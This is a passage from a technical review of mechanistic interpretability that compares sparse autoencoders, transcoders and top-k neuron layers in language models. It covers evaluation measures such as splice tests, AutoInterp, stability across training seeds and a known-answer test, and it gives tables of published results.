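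Researchers have not settled on a single rule. Plain top-k is still a common default, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it with k = 64 and four latents for every entry of the activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, as does *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which trains 65,536 latents on the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with k = 80. *Size Doesn't Matter* also scores the latents in a new way, but otherwise follows Gao and colleagues. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK with JumpReLU, the old ReLU design and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. Matryoshka training nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself, so that general features don't break up into narrow ones. *Size Doesn't Matter* and *Diminishing Returns*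 both train on 500 million tokens, far fewer than Bricken and colleagues used in 2023.

Many researchers download dictionaries instead of training their own. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the public collections for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use top-k, and Google's collection for Gemma uses JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended Google's collection to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) trained these dictionaries with the Matryoshka technique.

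### Transcoders and circuits

A circuit has to describe how one activation leads to another, which an SAE alone does not do. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output. A latent in the first SAE affects a latent in the second through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect depends on the input. The researcher can find that a latent for Polish surnames in the first SAE raises some latent in the second in one sentence, but not whether it does so in general or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

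In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with the transcoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The formulas are almost those of an SAE, but x is the MLP's input and the target is its output.

If a transcoder replaces every MLP, the direct influence of one latent on another has a simple form. Let latent i sit in an earlier layer and latent j in a later one, at the same token position. Latent i adds to the input of latent j the amount

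zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder column of i and eⱼ is the encoder row of j. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for every possible input. If the product is 0.4 and latent i has an activation of 3, it adds 1.2 to latent j's input in any text. Whether j then fires still depends on what other latents and attention contribute.

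The same calculation works for the model's input tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's encoder row by the vector of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent apparently fires on Eastern European surnames. They inferred this from the weights alone.

Researchers checked whether transcoder latents are as clear as SAE latents by examining 50 of each from the language model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference too small to favour either.

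Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer difference. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

A plain transcoder with 32 active latents can build its output from only 32 directions, while an ordinary MLP responds to many more directions in its input at once. The linear path models the part of the MLP's behaviour that is a matrix multiplication, and the latents model the rest.

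Paulo and colleagues used a version of the AutoInterp test whose passages covered ten levels of activation strength, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The table gives the results for 32 active latents and the rise in the model's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

| Model | Dictionary | Accuracy of descriptions | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 70.2% | 1.10% |
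| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder is better on both measures in all three models. However, some of its gain in predictive accuracy comes from W_skip, an ordinary dense matrix with no latents to describe. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that matrix to future work.

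The most elaborate dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent that reads at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One latent can then stand for a feature that would otherwise need a separate copy in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained top-k versions on Qwen3-8B with 360 active latents across 36 layers, and measured the share of variation in the MLP outputs that was left unexplained. With ten latents per layer, this was 27.6%. Letting the split vary by layer reduced it to 27.1%, because the middle layers are harder to reconstruct and received more latents. A JumpReLU version left 32.2% unexplained despite using 452 latents, and 41% of its dictionary was dead, compared with about 3% for the top-k versions. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU very sensitive to the size of its penalty, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

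They also found that BatchTopK left 27.0% unexplained during training but 29.0% afterwards, when thresholds replaced selection across the batch. They estimated a separate threshold for each latent, using only the batches in which it fired. For a rare latent, those were the batches where it was unusually strong, so its threshold was too high and it fired too rarely. The single threshold that Bussmann and colleagues use for all latents should reduce this problem.

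### Latents compared with the model's own neurons

All this work assumes that latents are more monosemantic than the units the model already has. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, using Gemma 2 2B and Google's SAEs for it. They used five datasets that label words or texts with concepts, such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions. For each concept, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs shared about 38% of these units in the model itself, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents.

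They also wanted to give credit to a unit that fires for several concepts but at clearly different strengths. For each unit they took the distribution of its activations under each of c concepts, p₁ to p_c, and computed

D = √(JSD / log₂ c), where JSD = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

H is entropy. D is 0 if the unit behaves the same way for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The score below is the average over all units.

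| Units | Active per token | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | all | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
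| SAE, 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE separated the concepts better than the model's own units did, and at equal width the sparser SAE always separated them better. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove concepts by weakening each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept. They measured how much more accuracy fell on that concept than on others. By this measure, the less sparse SAE removed the concept more precisely in seven of ten comparisons at equal width, though the sparser one usually did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

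The separation scores probably overstate how much sparsity helps. A unit whose activations all come from one concept scores 1 by definition, so a latent that fires on a single passage gets a perfect score. A latent that fires weakly for verbs and strongly for nouns also scores well, although it responds to both.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The "neurons" in this comparison are entries of the residual stream, a weak baseline that Takahashi and colleagues also used for TopK LM and that Gao and colleagues used when they found that latents were better at 61 classification tasks. The neurons inside the MLP are a fairer baseline.

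Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared MLP neurons with SAEs on five models, using tests developed for SAEs. They evaluated the raw neurons and a version that keeps only the ten strongest per token, with no retraining. One of the researchers then looked at 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B, without being told where they came from, and judged whether each had a recognisable pattern.

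| Units in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B | AutoInterp score | Variation in MLP output reproduced | Recognisable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | 0.710 | 100% | 14 |
| Ten strongest MLP neurons | 0.772 | 16% | 18 |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 70% | 15 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 64% | 27 |
| MLP neurons, random weights | 0.679 | 100% | not rated |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer little advantage over the model's own neurons, but the AutoInterp scores support this only in part. Neurons with random weights already score 0.679. The model's raw neurons score 0.03 higher than that, and the SAE latents 0.10 higher. The ten strongest neurons nearly match the SAE's score of 0.782, but they reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with the SAE's 70%. So the model's neurons can be nearly as clear as the latents or account for the whole layer,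 but not both. The results for Llama 3.1 8B follow the same pattern.

The human ratings are better evidence for Ye and colleagues' view, since SAE latents and neurons received similar ratings, though both were low. Ye and colleagues' annotator recognised a pattern in 15 of 50 SAE latents, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had recognised one in 38 of 50. The models and SAEs differed, but a gap this large suggests that such ratings depend heavily on the annotator's standards.

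Ye and colleagues also checked whether transcoder latents correspond to neurons by comparing the direction each latent writes with the direction each neuron writes. Only 3% of latents closely matched a neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 66% had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron. This comparison doesn't show whether the transcoder split mixed neurons into their parts, as intended, or found patterns that the MLP doesn't use.

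Units that are hard to describe can also be useful, if a few of them are enough to explain a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked units by their effect on the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then kept the highest-ranked units, fixed all others at their average activation, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

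Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because they used the MLP's output vector, whose entries are mixtures of all its neurons. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those entries. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with SAEs by changing how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages estimates from several partial versions of the input and tends to be noisy in deep models. Their replacement treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for the given input and needs only one backward pass. With it, a circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, though the model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. SAE circuits were no smaller for the same accuracy, even though they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit.

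They then traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

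A circuit can be small even if its neurons have more than one meaning. A polysemantic neuron can contribute to a simple behaviour such as subject-verb agreement while serving unrelated functions in other text. One of the neurons that push the model towards "Austin" has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to read easily, and they want better ways of grouping and describing them.

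## How much of the model's computation a sparse dictionary captures

A dictionary's reconstruction x̂ misses part of the activation x. Researchers usually report the size of the missing part, e = x − x̂, as a normalised error:

normalised error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An error of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is no better than guessing x̄ every time. One minus the normalised error is the explained variance.

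For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the error falls slowly as more compute goes into the SAE, along a curve that levels off at about 0.09. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active latents. Part of an activation may be unstructured noise that no sparse dictionary can compress, and losing it would do little harm. But e could also contain features the model relies on, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

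### The splice test

The splice test measures how much the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. Researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

The rise in loss is hard to judge without a point of comparison. Earlier work, including that of Bricken and colleagues, compared it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

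fraction recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues consider the score misleading, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, and almost any reconstruction does better. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the stream set to zero. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%, although the losses of two quite different language models can differ by only 0.18.

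"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) converts the loss into training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as pretraining compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the loss measured with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in. When the reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, the estimate was 10% of GPT-4's own pretraining compute. The SAE looks much worse by this measure than by the fraction of loss recovered.

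The damage can also depend heavily on the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*) spliced existing SAEs into Llama 3 8B at eight layers, one at a time. The table shows five of those layers. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 16.97 bits.

| Spliced layer | Loss in bits | Model's top prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.29 | 100% |
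| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% |

With an SAE at layer 4, the model predicts text little better than by guessing, partly because later layers amplify the error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed each reconstruction through the layers above it and found that errors from layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while errors from layers 24 to 30 started smaller and barely grew. They kept only the strongest latents on each token, whether or not the SAE had been trained that way, so the early-layer results may be worse than these SAEs would normally give. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

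Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal then turned these measurements into a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's loss on new text that they derive by way of the SAE. With unlimited test data, the limit is

spliced loss + average change in loss + 16.97 × η

where η is the share of new texts that need a latent the SAE never used on an earlier calibration sample. At layer 30 this comes to 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 7.2 bits. At layer 16 it is 17.05 bits, which is worse than guessing, so no amount of data could certify that layer or the three earlier ones they tested.

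Failing this test is informative, but passing it shows little, because any limit below the loss from uniform guessing counts as meaningful. Layer 20 passes with a limit of 12.5 bits, although the splice there changes the model's top prediction almost two-thirds of the time. The certificate also covers only predictions, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make no claim about whether the latents mean anything.

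### Replacing every MLP at once

A circuit that runs through many layers needs a dictionary at each of them, so errors can accumulate. In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the replacement model, replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoder outputs fully replace the MLPs, the model's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

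Researchers usually work with a local replacement model, built for one prompt. It copies the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original model's run on that prompt, and adds back the transcoder's error at each layer. These corrections make the local model match the original exactly however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate.

A more useful measure is how much of the explanation depends on the corrections. To find this, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the input tokens, the latents and the corrections influence each other and the predicted token. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels only through latents. The completeness score is based on the share of incoming influence at each step that comes from latents or input tokens, so a step that depends partly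 on corrections still gets partial credit.

Zhuo and colleagues scored their transcoders for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts, chosen so that the model predicted the next word correctly but not trivially and the answer was a rare token that didn't appear earlier in the text. The best version had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, so about 38% of the influence on the answer passed through at least one correction, which no latent describes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Those models are smaller and the prompts differ, so the gap may not come from the transcoders.

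How closely a replacement model matches the original also depends on the text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), on prompts written for one narrow kind of task, a replacement model for a network with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Researchers who want to explain behaviour on such prompts can measure agreement there first, because the 50% figure for general text may not apply.

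The result also depends on how researchers replace the layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures: replacing one MLP, replacing all of them but giving each transcoder the input that the original model would have produced, and replacing all of them and letting each transcoder read a stream that already contains errors from earlier transcoders. If the transcoders computed exactly what the MLPs compute, all three would give similar results. A difference indicates that the transcoders have learned something other than the MLPs' computation.

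A sparse dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still miss computation that affects the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared transcoders with versions of the MLPs that keep only a few of the model's own neurons active. Transcoders reconstructed individual MLPs better than the simplest of these versions. But when researchers replaced the MLPs throughout the model, transcoders changed its predictions substantially more than any neuron version did.

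### When a feature is missing

When a researcher finds no latent for a concept, the dictionary may have missed it or the model may not represent it, as in Takahashi and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge example. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes several ways a search can fail. The researcher may have read the wrong layer, or the dictionary's design may not suit the concept, for example if the model represents it with several directions together. The training text may mention the concept too rarely. If a concept occurs once in ten million tokens, an SAE trained on 500 million tokens gets only about 50 examples of it. The encoder may also fail to detect a direction that the dictionary contains.

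Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, that latent can stay off when the concept is present. One form of this is called absorption. For example, a latent for words starting with "s" might stay off for "snake" because a latent for snakes already represents that information. The inactive latent would then not be evidence that the word starts with another letter.

If a classifier trained on the raw activations with labelled examples detects a concept that no latent detects, the dictionary has missed something that the activations contain. But a classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't show that the concept plays a part in the model's computation.

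### Different seeds and different sizes

If an SAE's latents are the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. Top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations and should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

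A larger experiment shows that some latents are much more stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This threshold is far above chance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, but it allows the two directions to differ by about 45 degrees. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

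Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and repeated the splice test. Removing stable latents, the ones that kept reappearing, did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for how rarely unstable latents fire. Unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of spelling. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

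Many unstable latents, which differ between training seeds, may be different descriptions of the same thing. In an artificial dataset with 80 features in general positions and another 20 in a single plane, SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly but found different directions within the plane, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also occupied a similar region of the space from one seed to the next. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for top-k SAEs.

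In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so its dictionary had been incomplete.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily come closer to a complete list of the model's features. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that a larger SAE's latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a latent for a particular composer might be the sum of directions for music, a country and a century. Enlarging the dictionary can add such combinations as well as new features, and reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the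 two. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A high AutoInterp score is often the main evidence that a dictionary has found meaningful features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tests that evidence by applying the same methods to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. It reports that the metrics do not separate these models from trained ones. A random transformer still turns each word into its own vector and passes it along the residual stream, so an SAE can probably find latents that fire on particular words, and those are easy to describe.

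When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, while AutoInterp scores could remain high. Reappearing across seeds is therefore better evidence than a high AutoInterp score that a latent reflects something the model learned, though it doesn't establish what the latent means.

The opposite test keeps the trained model and makes the dictionary random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents. (Korznikov also led the work on Sparse Transformer.) They trained three kinds of restricted SAE. One kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder's. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep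 a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

The restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. They scored 0.87 on AutoInterp, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. Their single latents scored 0.69 against 0.72 at classifying texts, for example by sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test, which swaps latents to make a model place Paris in Japan and checks that it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

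These near-ties come mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a learned component 0.6 times the length of the whole vector. The fully frozen versions explained less variance (0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a trained SAE and 0.79 for the soft-frozen one) and scored about 0.6 on editing. Only about 30% of latents with a frozen encoder had AutoInterp scores above 0.7. But with a frozen decoder, single latents classified texts as well as trained ones at one sparsity setting, so that measure is very weak evidence of whether an SAE has learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

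The second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a plain top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all common ones.

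### Which latents affect the output

A latent can track a behaviour without influencing it. Researchers usually pick latents to study by finding those whose activation rises and falls with the behaviour, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines this approach. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the latent that one such method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

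Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. Predictions based on how a latent's activation varied with the output got the direction of the effect right in only 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the latent, were right in 91 to 97%. The activation-based method did worse than chance probably in part because it uses only the last token and predicts no effect for latents that fire elsewhere.

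Reconstruction error can also distort experiments that switch latents off. If a researcher replaces x with an edited reconstruction, the result combines the edit with the loss of e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error in place:

x′ = W_dec z′ + b + e = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited version of the latents z. Only the intended change then reaches the rest of the model. Even a successful edit can mislead. In one reported case, an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model had not been using.

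The top-k rule adds a problem, because a small change can replace one latent in the top k with another. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in five public pairs of top-k SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Switching off one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases.

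A standard attribution graph keeps the original set of active latents, so it misses changes in which latents are active. For one pair of SAEs, its median error in predicting the change at the next layer was 0.739, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li built a graph that chooses the top k latents again after each change, which reduced the median error to 0.121.

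The new graph describes the latents better than the standard graph but predicts the model's behavior less well. Li used both graphs to predict how switching off a latent would affect the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the new one, and 0.237 for predicting no effect. When latents swap in and out of the top k, the SAE's reconstruction moves 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the model's activation, and an opposite movement in e cancels the excess. Much of the switching therefore comes from the SAE's own selection rule. In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, latents turning on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, against 73 to 84% for top-k. The evidence on outputs comes from one task and one very small model, so it may not generalize.

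Li's results also help explain why seeds disagree. A graph from one seed, rewritten in terms of another seed's latents, kept 85% of its content, but only 47% when restricted to latents that were active in the second SAE. Most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. The two SAEs had learned largely compatible directions but often differed in which latents exceeded the cutoff.

### A test with a known answer

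All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model. Korznikov and colleagues can test dictionaries directly on Sparse Transformer, the children's-story model, because they know the vector that each of its MLP neurons writes. A perfect dictionary for a layer would contain every vector that the layer's neurons write.

They trained an SAE on the output of layer 2 and a transcoder on the same layer. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, which are the true numbers for the layer. For each true output vector, Korznikov and colleagues found the most similar latent direction in the dictionary, then averaged the cosine similarities over all 8,192 neurons:

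score = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

where vᵢ is the vector that neuron i writes and dⱼ is the direction that latent j writes. A score of 1 would mean that the dictionary contained every true vector. If the latents pointed in random directions, the best match would still average about 0.24, because there are 8,192 chances to find a similar direction in a space of 256 dimensions.

The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, with normalised errors of 0.038 and 0.010. The SAE thus explained 96% of the variation in the layer's output, but the average score of its directions was closer to a random dictionary's than to a perfect match. The transcoder came much nearer to a perfect match, though a cosine of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder's input directions, which determine when a latent fires, matched the neurons' true input patterns less well, scoring 0.564.

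The SAE didn't learn the correct dictionary, even though the conditions suited it well. An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, each with a positive weight. Here that assumption was exactly true, and the SAE had the right number of latents and the right k. Setting its decoder to the layer's own output matrix would have given it the correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can reach low reconstruction error with directions the model doesn't use. A transcoder has less freedom to do this, since it must also predict from the input when each direction should appear.

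The SAE may also have failed because its encoder could not use the true dictionary, even though the SAE could represent it. The encoder has to infer which eight of 8,192 neurons fired from a single vector of 256 numbers. If the true vectors pointed in random directions and all eight active neurons had strength 1, measuring the output along each true vector would give readings of up to about 0.67 for inactive neurons. Weakly active neurons would be hard to tell apart from inactive ones. The transcoder receives the layer's input, where the model's own weights separate the neurons exactly. If this explanation is right, training favored other directions because of the encoder's limits, and a better encoder might recover more of the true ones. Whatever the cause, the problem could not be detected from the SAE's error, which was low even though most of its directions were wrong.

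Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with other sparsity rules, using three random seeds for each:

| Rule for both dictionaries | Transcoder score | SAE score | Transcoder error | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| Top-k, k = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

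The transcoder did better every time. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on having the same form as the layer, since none of these rules matches the layer's own. This is only partly convincing, because every transcoder in the table still multiplies the input by a matrix, keeps a few strong values and multiplies by a second matrix, which is very nearly what a top-k layer does. An ordinary MLP has hundreds or thousands of partly active neurons and no sparse form to recover, so a transcoder trained on one may do much worse.

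The experiment also covers only one layer of a five-layer model trained only on simple stories, and it sets both dictionaries to the correct size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. These conditions probably raise both methods' scores. The SAE's score is therefore the more useful result, because it shows that an SAE can miss most of a layer's true directions even when its assumptions hold exactly. The transcoder's 0.709 isn't a reliable estimate of how much a transcoder recovers from an ordinary language model.

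## What a top-k layer guarantees and what it leaves open

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on Sparse Transformer that reconstructed a layer's output with an error of under 4%, yet most of the SAE's directions were wrong. This kind of mistake can't happen when studying the layer's own neurons, because they don't have to be reconstructed.

### An exact sum

Write S for the set of neurons that fire at one token position, aᵢ for the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ for its column of the output matrix. The layer's output is

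MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

The vectors vᵢ don't change after training, so with k = 8, eight neuron numbers and their activations fully record what the layer added at that position. A splice test using them would show no damage. The neurons are also part of the model, so if an investigator finds none for a concept, the layer has no dedicated neuron for it.

An ordinary MLP's output is also an exact sum of its neurons' vectors, but the sum has far too many terms to read. In the ordinary mixture of experts that Yang and colleagues measured, about 4,091 of 4,096 neurons were active on each token. A top-k layer's sum is exact because it uses the model's own neurons, and short because of the top-k rule.

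Even with an exact sum, the effect of a single neuron can be defined in two ways. With the six values (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4, 2.2, 0.9) again and k = 2, the second and fifth neurons fire. If an experimenter sets the second neuron to zero after the top-k selection, only the fifth still fires. If the experimenter sets it to zero before the selection, the fourth neuron, at 1.4, fires in its place. The first method isolates what the neuron's own vector contributes, while the second shows what the model would do if that neuron had not responded.

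The sum is just as exact at every stage of training, so a researcher can follow one unit from an early copy of the model to the finished one, as Takahashi and colleagues did with the "work" unit. Korznikov and colleagues published copies of all 35 of their models at every tenth of training. Some neurons in these models can't be followed all the way through, because resampling gives new random weights to neurons that rarely fire, and the same number then refers to a different unit.

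Nobody has yet shown how similar the neurons would be across training runs, since all 35 models started from the same random seed. Differences would matter less here than they do for SAEs, because two SAEs with different latents are competing descriptions of the same model, while two top-k models are different models whose neurons are part of the models themselves.

### Why a neuron can still have several meanings

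The sum shows which neurons fired, but not what makes each one fire. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested the extreme case by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models have no superposition, because they never add two neurons' vectors together. Their neurons still had mixed meanings, and the team used a small example to explain why.

Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

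If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. In the other three quarters of cases the neuron is off, whether the answer is B, C or D, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/3. The loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron has two meanings and fires on both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, whether the neuron is on or off, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

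The example extends to more neurons. With m neurons of which at most one fires, the layer has m + 1 possible states, one for each neuron and one for silence. N equally common features therefore fall into m + 1 groups. A group of n features comes up n/N of the time and costs ln n each time, so the loss is

L = Σ (n/N) ln n, summed over the groups

This is lowest when the groups are as even as possible, because n ln n rises faster as n grows. For example, groups of five and one contribute 5 ln 5 + 1 ln 1 = 8.05 to the sum before dividing by N. Moving one feature to the smaller group gives groups of four and two, which contribute 6.93. The table shows the results for eight features.

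| Neurons (m) | Most even grouping | Its loss | Loss if every neuron has one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
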